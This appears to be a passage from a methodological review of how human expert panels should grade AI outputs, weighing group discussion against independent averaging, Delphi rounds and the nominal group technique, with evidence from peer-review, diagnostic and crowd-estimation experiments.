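Suppose five physicians meet to grade the fever answer. If they anchor on the first grade they hear, a physician who opens with a 4 pulls the others towards 4, and the panel would settle on a lower grade if someone else opened with a 2. If they defer to status, they adopt the grade given by the professor of paediatrics, whether she speaks first or last. If they conform, a physician who came in with a 2 moves to a 4 because the other four all said 4, regardless of their status.

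The panel may also spend its time on points every grader has already noticed. Perhaps all five noticed that the answer is accurate and clearly written, but only one noticed that it never says when to see a doctor. If they spend their ten minutes on accuracy and clarity, the omission may never come up.

Anchoring, deference to status and conformity are hard to tell apart by watching a meeting. If a professor speaks first and gives a 4, and everyone agrees, each of the three would explain the agreement, and so would a good argument. Separating them takes an experiment that changes only the speaking order, only the names people see, or only the grades they see.

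### Anchoring on the first grade

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, varied which reviewer was asked to speak first at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They chose borderline papers whose reviewers had given different scores. For 755 of these papers, picked at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion and then asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers each time so that the participants would stay the same and only the order would differ. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment.

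Many reviewers complied, so the most favourable reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second. The openers' own scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Anchoring on the opening view should have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Reviewers' average scores rose by 0.01 points in both groups, and the openers moved towards their colleagues.

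This null result suggests that anchoring has little or no effect in discussions of this kind. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances with a favourable opener to 1 point more. The requests changed who opened for only about 44% of papers, so the effect of actually going first could be roughly twice as large, but that would still raise the upper limit to only about 2 points.

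A live grading meeting may be different. The ICML reviewers had already submitted written reviews with scores and could read one another's before replying, so the opening comment was rarely the first opinion they saw. If the five physicians arrive with only a vague impression of the fever answer, the first grade spoken will be the first opinion the others hear.

In a 1987 study by McGuire and colleagues, which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. But the first speakers had chosen to go first, and people who do so may also be more assertive. Weisband tested this in 1992 by choosing some first speakers at random, and they had much less influence than volunteers. The groups knew the choice was random, which may have made them take those speakers less seriously. Still, some of what looks like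 anchoring is probably the influence of confident people who tend to speak first.

### Deference to senior graders

The clearest evidence of deference comes from another AI research conference, UAI 2022. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers to typed discussions where reviewers either could or could not see one another's names. They classed professors and professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior.

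The researchers then checked whose original score had been closest to the final decision. For an accepted paper, this was the reviewer with the highest score, and for a rejected paper, the one with the lowest. Each condition had 242 papers with at least one senior and one junior reviewer. A senior reviewer was closest for 50% of papers when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. A junior reviewer was closest for 25% with names visible and 29% with names hidden, and the remaining papers had ties between the two ranks. The overall shift towards senior reviewers was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

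The official who oversaw each paper could see the names in both conditions, so the difference presumably arose among the reviewers. Part of it may have arisen because senior researchers made up 63% of reviewers in the condition with names and 58% in the other, so their scores would have been closest slightly more often anyway. The trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance, so it could not show that the extra influence was "undue", as Rastogi and colleagues call it. If senior reviewers are usually right, some deference to them would improve decisions.

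Junior reviewers posted about as often when names were visible (0.57 posts per paper) as when they were hidden (0.58). Senior reviewers posted less when their names were visible, 0.40 times per paper compared with 0.49. Their opinions seem to have counted for more even though they said less, so a chair who gives everyone equal time won't necessarily prevent deference.

### Conformity to other people's grades

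Experts can conform without meeting. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment, described in *Social Influence among Experts*, within a real competition for biomedical research funding. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to score 47 proposals. After scoring independently, 247 of them saw scores that supposedly came from other, anonymous reviewers and could revise their own. The researchers had invented these scores, setting them at random above or below the reviewer's own. They used only the reviewers' original scores to make the awards.

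Reviewers revised their scores 47% of the time after seeing invented scores attributed to colleagues. They could reasonably think a colleague might have noticed something, but the invented scores contained no information about the proposals, so following them could make a score more accurate only by luck.

Very highly cited reviewers revised 24% less often than the rest, and women revised 13% more often than men, although nobody could see any names. A panel's grades can therefore move towards those of its eminent members because those members revise less often, and hiding names, as the UAI trial did, would not prevent this.

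Reviewers were also more likely to lower very good scores (64% of the time) than to raise very bad ones (24%). If physicians do the same, the one who gave the fever answer a 4 is more likely to change their grade than the one who gave it a 2. That is useful if a low grade usually means someone has found a real fault. But it could also lower grades throughout an evaluation, which would matter when comparing them with a fixed pass mark.

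In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in groups of 12 and asked them six questions with known answers, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student answered every question five times in private and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. Seeing others' estimates greatly narrowed the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the error of the group's combined estimate. It also made students more confident.

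An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how individuals can get closer to the truth while the group does not:

squared error of the mean grade = average squared error of the individual grades − variance of the grades

Suppose an answer deserves a 3 and four physicians give it 2, 4, 5 and 5. Their mean grade is 4, which has a squared error of 1. The average individual squared error is 2.5 and the variance of the grades is 1.5. If the physicians then confer and all settle on 4, the average individual squared error falls to 1 and the variance to 0. They are now unanimous and more accurate on average, but the panel's grade is still one point too high.

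Lorenz and colleagues' result does not always hold. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which group feedback improved accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on how much a few people dominate and on how the first estimates are distributed.

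In both the funding and the student experiments, people revised their answers in private, so they had no one to please. A meeting adds social pressure. Teplitskiy and colleagues note that in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, some participants later admitted publicly giving obviously wrong answers, partly to avoid angering the others.

### Faults that only one grader noticed

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that groups often fail to pool what their members know because they mostly discuss information that everyone already has. They studied this by giving members different facts about candidates. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates the design with a group of three. All three know the same three points in favour of Candidate B. Each also knows two points in favour of Candidate A, but only one of these is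 common to all three. Each member therefore sees B ahead by three points to two, although together they know four points in favour of A. In the experiment, groups whose members all had the full information chose A 83% of the time, so A's advantage was easy enough to see when everyone had all the facts.

Facts that everyone noticed are more likely to come up in discussion than facts only one person noticed, even if nobody is timid or biased. Suppose each of five physicians has a 40% chance of mentioning something they noticed. A feature that all five noticed will come up with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, compared with 40% for an omission that only one noticed.

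Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the rest among them so that the right choice wasn't obvious to anyone before the discussion. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

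Grading a treatment plan is a much more complex task than choosing between two professors, and the problem may be worse in grading. According to the University of Kansas' *Shared Information Bias*, Stewart and Stasser argued in 1998 that the bias is strongest on ambiguous tasks that call for judgement, because members aim for consensus rather than a correct solution. Time pressure also seems to strengthen it. Graders reading a long AI output can easily notice different things, such as a dangerous dose on page 12. If nobody mentions the dose to the panel, its members can agree on a good grade without anyone yielding to anyone else.

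### Agreement within panels and between panels

Agreement is good evidence when graders reach it separately. If two graders each get 80% of pass/fail items right and their errors are independent, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. If one of them adopts the other's grade, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. After a meeting, an evaluator can't tell from the final grades how much the graders copied each other.

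One check is to give several panels the same items. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and divided them into four panels. The panels assessed overlapping sets from a pool of 25 real grant applications, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. Before each panel met, three assigned reviewers read and scored each application. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores and the other members scored the application privately.

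The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but can handle more than two graders and missing grades.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

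Members of the same panel barely agreed at first and agreed fairly well after discussion, but agreement between panels ended up no better than chance. The application the researchers call "Molloy" shows how this can happen. In each of the two panels that discussed it, the assigned reviewers' first scores averaged 3.0. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers later announced a 4. The chair remarked that this was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised. All three then changed to 5, a worse score, and the panel's final average was 5.0. The other panel gave the application a 3.0.

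Pier and colleagues call remarks like the chair's "score calibration talk" and found 71 instances, lasting about half an hour in total. They argue that such talk gives each panel its own understanding of what a score means. The slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) report a correlation of 0.94 between the time spent on this talk and the convergence of reviewers' scores. With only four panels, this is weak evidence that the talk caused the convergence.

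Panels can also drift apart because a few members carry too much weight. If three graders make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, and the panel's grade is a weighted average of theirs, its error has a standard deviation of:

√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

If three graders make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in their equally weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.58 points. If one grader's view counts for 60% and the others' for 20% each, it is 0.66. If two graders adopt the third's grade, it is 1.00. The panel is then unanimous but no more accurate than one person, and two such panels will typically differ by 1.7 times as much as two panels that averaged independent grades. Anchoring and deference both increase the panel's error because they shift weight to one grader.

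In the NIH experiment, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores rose from 0.71 to 1.31 points after discussion on the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed (p = 0.051). Discussion probably didn't cause all of this increase. Each panel discussed only applications that its own reviewers had scored well, so the first scores for these 12 were bound to be close together, and almost any rescoring would have spread them out.

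Other studies support the more modest claim that discussion does not bring separate panels closer to each other. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which assessed the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar study of hospital care reviews, in which Hofer and colleagues found that discussion raised agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between reviewers from different pairs.

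Experts sometimes largely agree before they discuss. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of an EU research funding programme, found that reviewers' independent scores agreed closely with each other and with the scores they settled on in meetings. Only one group, usually of three experts, assessed each proposal, so the data can't show whether a second group would have reached the same score. Discussion may also change few outcomes. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

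### Safeguards for live meetings

Hiding names has the most direct support, because the UAI trial randomised it. It also had little downside there. Reviewers posted about 10% more when they were anonymous, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they were no less polite. Names are hard to hide around a table, but the physicians could discuss the grades in a typed forum under code names. Switching to a teleconference probably isn't enough. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* found no significant difference in the spread of panel members' scores between the two formats.

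Evaluators should also have graders write down their grades and reasons before the meeting, though the evidence that this prevents undue influence is mixed. The ICML reviewers wrote reviews first and showed no anchoring on the opening speaker, but the trial had no comparison group without written reviews. The NIH reviewers also wrote reviews first, and their panels still disagreed. Writing may help more with unshared information. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, summarising a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. Graders may cling to what they wrote, but the written grades let the evaluator measure agreement before the discussion and see who changed their grades afterwards.

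A chair can use the written reasons to put faults that only one grader noticed at the top of the agenda. Winquist and Larson's result suggests that this would be a better use of time than reviewing the points everyone listed. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a more formal remedy, an advocacy procedure, in *Information sampling and group decision making*. Groups that used it discussed more information than groups in unstructured discussion, but this included more of the shared information, which made no difference to decisions in Winquist and Larson's groups.

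The case for having junior members speak first is weaker. Neither conference trial tested it, since the ICML trial varied speaking order by opinion, not rank. But ICML's null result suggests that order matters little once everyone has written a review, and junior reviewers at UAI spoke up as much when names were shown as when they were hidden. Weisband's randomly chosen speakers had less influence than volunteers, so if the chair tells a junior physician to go first, that physician may not gain much influence. Having junior members speak first may still help when nobody has written anything beforehand.

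Rotating the chair would stop one person from influencing every item, so a lenient or severe chair would add scattered errors to a reference set instead of a consistent bias. But it wouldn't have stopped the chair's remark from moving three scores on the Molloy application. For a single important grade, it makes more sense to ask the chair not to comment on scores.

A private final vote protects graders who still disagree but don't want to say so openly. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration panels do something similar, discussing in the open and then voting with hidden buttons. But a private vote can't undo a change of mind, and both Teplitskiy's reviewers and Lorenz's students changed their answers in private.

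What voters hear just before they vote also matters. Under the NIH procedure, members who score privately are expected to stay within the range that the assigned reviewers have just announced, or to say openly that they are outside it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. If the five physicians are to vote privately on the fever answer, nobody should read out a provisional grade first.

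## When does discussion give a better grade than independent averaging?

Discussion should give a better grade when one expert can show the others something they missed, or when the experts read the rubric differently. There is little evidence that it beats averaging independent grades when nobody can prove a grade right, as with most overall quality scores. Averaging also costs less and avoids the anchoring, deference and conformity that can distort a discussion, so it is a sensible default.

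### Why averaging works

Suppose n physicians grade the fever answer. Each grade contains an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two physicians have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides this variance by n², so:

variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If three physicians' individual errors each have a standard deviation of one point and are independent (ρ = 0), the variance of their mean is 1/3 and its standard deviation is 0.58 points. If the correlation ρ between each pair of errors is 0.5, the variance is (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or 2/3, and the standard deviation is 0.82 points.

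| Graders | Error of the mean, ρ = 0 | Error of the mean, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 |

At a correlation of 0.5, three graders together are only as accurate as one and a half independent ones, and a panel of any size would still have an error of at least 0.71 points.

Discussion is justified only if the consensus grade has a lower error than the figure in the table. With three graders whose errors are independent, the consensus error must be below 0.58 points, but if their errors already have a correlation of 0.5, it only needs to be below 0.82. Discussion is therefore hardest to justify when the graders' errors are still largely independent.

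The formula leaves out shared bias, which averaging never reduces but discussion sometimes can. Suppose all three physicians overgrade by one point and their other errors are independent. Their mean has a typical error of √(1² + 1/3), or 1.15 points. If discussion halved the bias but led everyone to adopt one member's grade, the typical error would be √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.12 points. The panel's grade would be slightly more accurate than the mean, even though it lost all the benefit of averaging three graders' independent errors.

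### Demonstrable and non-demonstrable answers

A grader's judgment is demonstrable if the grader can show the others that it is right. For example, a grader can show that the fever answer has a warning in its last line, that a dose is wrong, or that a calculation is faulty. The number of points to deduct for a missing warning is demonstrable only if the rubric specifies it.

Suppose each of three physicians has a 30% chance of noticing a wrong dose in a long treatment plan, independently of the others. A majority vote catches the error only if at least two of them notice it:

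3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If they discuss the plan, one is enough, provided that she mentions the dose and the others check it:

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

Discussion catches the error 66% of the time and voting 22%, but this advantage depends on the other physicians being able to check a reported fault. Suppose each physician also has a 10% chance of seeing a serious fault where there is none. If whoever raises a fault always persuades the rest, the panel will wrongly condemn 27% of sound plans, while a majority vote would condemn 2.8%. The others can reject a false alarm about a demonstrable fault by looking up the dose, but on a matter of taste they can only decide whether to believe whoever raised it.

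The same reasoning applies when graders have different information. A pharmacologist who knows about a drug interaction can show her colleagues the reference, which gives them information they would not get from averaging their grades.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) mentions a similar distinction in research on groups, between "aggregating numbers" and "sharing reasons". On this view, people making predictions should combine their numbers, while people solving problems need to exchange arguments. Grading an AI output usually involves some of each. Three physicians grading a treatment plan could discuss whether the dose is wrong, then separately grade the plan's clarity.

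### The retina specialists

A well-known example of discussion in AI evaluation comes from Google researchers who were building a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded each photograph in a test set on a five-step scale. They then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they reached a consensus.

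The table compares that consensus with the same specialists' majority vote before discussion, for the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade.

| Consensus grade | Photographs | Vote was the same | Vote was lower | Vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | 0 | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

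Discussion changed the majority grade on only 113 photographs (6%), but it raised the grade on 97 of them. The majority vote had identified 185 (88.1%) of the 210 cases graded moderate or worse by consensus. Individually, the three specialists had identified between 74.4% and 82.1%.

Krause and colleagues judged the vote against the consensus reached in discussion, so their figures can't show that voting misses 12% of serious cases and that discussion finds them. Every change the specialists made in discussion counts as a correction. If one of them had persuaded the other two that a speck of dust was a lesion, that photograph would have counted as a case the vote missed. The specialist who caught 82.1% may have been the most accurate or the most persuasive. The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so any error that all three made remained in the consensus.

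Still, there is some reason to think the consensus was better. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 on which their majority vote differed from the consensus. The specialist attributed 36% of the differences to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), 20% to artefacts such as dust on the lens, and 16% to confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage. A grader can point to most of these things on the photograph, and dust tends to recur in the same place across photographs. So the disputes were largely of the demonstrable kind, and a panel member who noticed a microaneurysm could show it to the other two. But the reviewer came from the same specialty as the panel, and the results don't include an independent test such as a more detailed scan.

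The ophthalmologists' results are also good evidence for voting, since they hadn't helped set the standard. Individually, they caught 75% to 76% of the cases that the specialists had graded by consensus as moderate or worse. By majority vote, they caught 83.8%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

The choice of standard also affected how much the new model appeared to improve on an earlier one. The researchers measured both models by the area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased photograph above a randomly chosen healthy one. The score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 when judged by the specialists' vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when judged by the consensus. Krause and colleagues regard the consensus as the more rigorous standard. But the new model scored the same against both, and the researchers had tuned it on other photographs graded by the same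 consensus procedure, so its score doesn't show which standard is closer to the truth.

### A sharper definition of the grades

The specialists also found that they had been using the scale differently. For example, the official definitions did not make clear whether an image with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. They said afterwards they had graded more precisely than is usual in everyday practice.

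The specialists had been applying different rules for macular oedema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol specified one (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye). A majority vote would have followed whichever rule two of the three were using. After the discussion, the specialists reassessed every photograph in which the condition might be present, so they also applied the correct rule to photographs on which they had agreed.

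Grant reviewers can also use a scale differently without anyone realising it. Pier and colleagues recorded one panel member challenging a reviewer who had given an application a 4, on a scale where 1 is best, because his comments sounded to her more like a 5. He listed the application's strengths and said he would give it a 2 if the applicants fixed one weakness and resubmitted. She asked whether he meant the 4 as encouragement, and he agreed that he did. If the panel had averaged the scores without discussion, nobody would have known that this 4 was partly a message to the applicants.

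But different panels may settle on different definitions. Four panels discussed that application, and their assigned reviewers' average scores ranged from 2.7 to 3.3 before discussion and from 2.7 to 4.3 afterwards. An AI evaluation can avoid this problem and keep the benefit of discussion if graders discuss a sample of answers and write what they agree into the rubric, and everyone then grades the remaining answers independently. The discussion improves the rubric, and errors in the later grades can still cancel.

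### Discussion in several separate groups

The strongest evidence for discussion comes from an experiment in which Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then had a minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, after which everyone answered all eight again alone.

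Averaging the consensus answers of three groups gave a more accurate result than averaging the first answers of 15 people. Averaging the consensus answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of all 1,400 people in the groups with complete data. Answering a second time doesn't explain the improvement, because on questions the groups hadn't discussed, second answers reduced the error of the average by less than 3%.

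However, one group's consensus was no better than the average of five independent answers, and the average of two groups' consensus answers was no better than the average of ten independent answers. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made the consensus answers less biased but also made them differ more between groups, as it did with the grant panels. For a single group, these effects roughly offset each other. Averaging several groups cancels much of the variation between them and keeps the reduction in bias.

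Most AI evaluations have only one panel, and on these questions a single panel would have done as well by averaging its members' independent answers. An evaluator with 12 physicians could instead form four panels of three, let each discuss the answer separately, and average across the panels. Collecting a private grade from each physician after the discussion may be better still. In the experiment, the average of people's revised private answers was generally more accurate than the average of their groups' consensus answers, though this varied by question. Averaging the revised answers of five people from five different groups was also more accurate, on average, than averaging the first answers of the whole auditorium.

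Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, compared discussion with averaging in pairs of people. When the possible estimates covered a wide range, discussion improved accuracy by helping pairs prevent or remove extreme errors. When the range had natural limits, discussing independent estimates was about as accurate as averaging them. Grading on a scale of 1 to 5 is closer to the second case, because the scale limits how wrong a grade can be, whereas a guess at the height of a tower can be wrong by a factor of ten. This fits the essay study by Johnson and his colleagues, in which discussed and averaged scores came almost equally close to an expert committee's scores.

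Discussion probably adds little to the accuracy of an overall score on a short scale, because the grades are bounded. It helps more when an evaluator asks experts how many hours a professional would need for a task that an AI system has completed, because an expert who misunderstood the task might answer 200 when the others answer 10.

Minson and colleagues also found that discussion greatly harmed accuracy on both kinds of task when the partners hadn't first made independent estimates, because they considered too narrow a range of answers. This is a further reason to have the physicians write down their grades before they meet.

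### Pairs and confidence

Two graders who disagree about a pass or fail have no majority, and an average of half a pass may be useless. One option is to follow whoever is more confident. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether pairs could do this by talking. Participants saw two very brief displays and had to say which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When partners disagreed, they discussed the displays and gave a joint answer.

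Bahrami and colleagues measured how sensitive each person was to small differences in contrast. If the members tell each other accurately how sure they are and follow the surer one, theory predicts that:

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Here s₁ and s₂ are the members' own sensitivities. With values of 1 and 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.27, which is better than either member's. With 1 and 0.3 it is 0.92, so the better member should work alone. The pair breaks even with its better member when the weaker one is about 41% as sensitive as the stronger.

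The results fitted this prediction. Pairs with similar abilities did better than their better member. When the researchers secretly made one member's display harder to see, the advantage disappeared, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better member alone. Pairs who could share only their choices, not how sure they were, gained nothing. Pairs who never learned the right answers still gained, which is encouraging for graders without an answer key.

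The pairs may not have needed to talk, though. Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* notes that the same benefit appears on this visual task without using the pair's joint response. According to MindBlog's *Further work on when two heads are better or worse than one* (2012), the psychologist Asher Koriat found that selecting the answer given with the highest confidence worked best on tasks with two alternatives. An evaluator could apply this rule by asking graders to record their confidence with each grade.

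How much discussion helps depends on how often the more confident grader is right. Suppose two physicians each get 80% of pass/fail grades right and make independent errors. They are both right on 64% of answers and disagree on 32%. Settling the disagreements by coin toss leaves accuracy at 80%. If the more confident physician is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, following her raises accuracy to 88%. If her confidence reflects only her temperament, accuracy stays at 80%. If a false belief is common in the profession, the more confident physician may be the one who is wrong. A developer can estimate which case applies by including some answers with known faults in the set to be graded.

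### Pooled medical diagnoses

Research on diagnosis shows that combining experts' independent judgments can improve accuracy without discussion. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' and medical students' separate diagnoses of online cases into weighted lists. Lists from as few as two people were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, report that pooling improved accuracy in simulated groups of general practitioners.

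Pooling can still be worse than relying on one very good expert. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that combined readings of spine images were on average better than a single reader's. They beat the best reader in the group only when the readers had similar abilities, much as with the pairs in the contrast experiment. If the evaluator doesn't know who grades best, as is usual with a new panel, pooling is the safer choice.

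These results show that a panel that outperforms its average member hasn't necessarily benefited from meeting. They don't show that pooling beats discussion, because they compare pooled judgments with those of individuals.

Open-ended judgements are harder to pool. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* notes that most earlier research used tasks with a fixed set of categories. Barnett and colleagues needed human experts to decide whether each diagnosis matched the correct one, which took time and introduced another source of disagreement. Evaluators have the same difficulty with graders' comments. A computer can average scores of 4 and 2, but someone has to read the physicians' reasons to see that "unsafe at home" and "no advice on when to seek help" refer to the same missing warning.

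### People judging arguments by AI systems

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares discussion and voting on AI outputs. In the experiment, non-experts had to choose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar scientific topic. They first read a debate in which two copies of a language model each defended one claim. In one condition, groups of two to four then discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator.

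Discussion added almost nothing to what participants had learned from reading the debate. They chose the true claim 63.0% of the time after reading it and 62.2% after discussing it. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting without discussion, and report that voting gave the largest gains, from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. But the voting groups gained more only because they started lower, and they ended up about as accurate as the people who had discussed the debate. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%, which, judging by the percentages, was two more correct decisions out of 72. So the experiment doesn't show that voting is clearly better than discussion.

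Among participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74.0% were right, compared with 61.3% overall.

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, giving some a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate without having to agree, while seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate. This fits the idea that discussion helps only when participants know different things. However, the mixed panels also had varied personas, and models with planted beliefs may not behave like physicians with real ones.

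### Expert review without an answer key

Grant applications and hospital records have no answer key, but discussion did not bring separate groups of reviewers much closer together, which is some evidence about accuracy. If discussion had greatly reduced each group's random error, two groups' grades for the same item should have differed less afterwards.

Comparing groups doesn't measure the bias they share, though. Two panels could each stop being too lenient and still disagree as much as before. Additional expert review can also fail to settle the answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, two adjudicators examined some of the same chatbot outputs for medical errors, and their agreement was low.

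Expecting a discussion may improve graders' initial grades. Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, argues from an exploratory study of grant panels that reviewers who expect a discussion assess applications more systematically because they care about their reputations. If she is right, comparing grades from before and after a meeting misses part of the meeting's value. An evaluator might get some of the same effect in less time by telling graders that they'll have to defend a random sample of their grades.

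Discussion can also make graders less willing to listen to others afterwards. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* summarises research by Minson and Mueller in which pairs who had estimated together gave less weight to another pair's estimate than individuals gave to another individual's. The pairs' first estimates were more accurate, but their greater confidence explained their reluctance to use outside opinions. Physicians who have just agreed on a grade may therefore be harder for a pharmacologist to correct, so it makes sense to bring her in before they agree.

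### Choosing between them

The table gives the better-supported method for each condition. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than grading long AI outputs.

| Condition | Better-supported method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One grader can show the others a missed fact or error | Discussion, with the others checking the point | Probability argument; causes of error in Krause and colleagues |
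| Graders hold different relevant information | Discussion that starts with what only one grader knows | Winquist and Larson's experiment on choosing a professor |
| Graders read the rubric differently | Discuss a sample, amend the rubric, then grade independently | Shared definitions in Krause and colleagues |
| Overall score on a short scale, with no demonstrable answer | Averaging, which is about as accurate and costs less | Minson and colleagues; Johnson's essay study |
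| Numerical estimate with a very wide possible range | Independent estimates, then discussion | Minson and colleagues |
| Enough graders for four or more separate panels | Discussion within panels, then averaging across them | Navajas and colleagues |
| Two graders split on pass/fail, and confidence tracks accuracy | The more confident grader's answer | Bahrami and colleagues; Koriat's rule |
| Confidence is unrelated to accuracy and errors are largely independent | Averaging, or a majority vote of three or more | Averaging formula; pooled diagnoses |
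| One grader is known to be far better than the rest | That grader alone | Bahrami and colleagues; pooled spine readings |

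## How do Delphi rounds and the nominal group technique settle contested grades?

Delphi and the nominal group technique both have experts grade an item, exchange reasons and then grade it again in private. Delphi panellists exchange reasons anonymously, usually in writing, while members of a nominal group discuss them aloud. In experiments, Delphi panels have usually given more accurate answers than ordinary meetings, and somewhat more accurate answers than simple averages. But those experiments mostly used forecasts and factual questions, and few evaluators have used either method to grade AI outputs.

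### How the procedures work

Suppose physicians' grades differ widely on 20 chatbot answers, and the evaluator recruits nine new physicians to settle them. In a Delphi, each physician first grades every answer alone and writes a short reason for each grade. A facilitator then calculates the median and spread for each answer and compiles the reasons without names. Each physician sees their own grade beside this summary and grades again. *Quality indicators for safe and effective medication use in long‐term care facilities*, a Delphi study, gave its panellists this kind of feedback in the second round. The rounds continue until the grades satisfy a stopping rule, and the final grade is the median or mean of the last round.

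*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of Delphi in which experts answered four questionnaires, and only those whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to defend or reconsider them. It seems better to ask everyone for reasons, since two physicians can give the same grade for different reasons.

The facilitator can influence the result by leaving a reason out of the summary or making it sound weaker than it was. In *Do’s and Don’ts in Mealtime Management for People with Oropharyngeal Dysphagia*, the people who ran the Delphi also voted in it and could see how each expert had voted. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing a facilitator who doesn't grade and by circulating the reasons word for word.

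A nominal group completes the whole process in one meeting. The physicians grade the answer silently, then take turns giving their reasons while the facilitator lists them. They ask one another to clarify points, and then each grades again in private. These second grades count equally toward the final grade. Because everyone takes a turn, a fault that only one physician noticed has a good chance of coming up.

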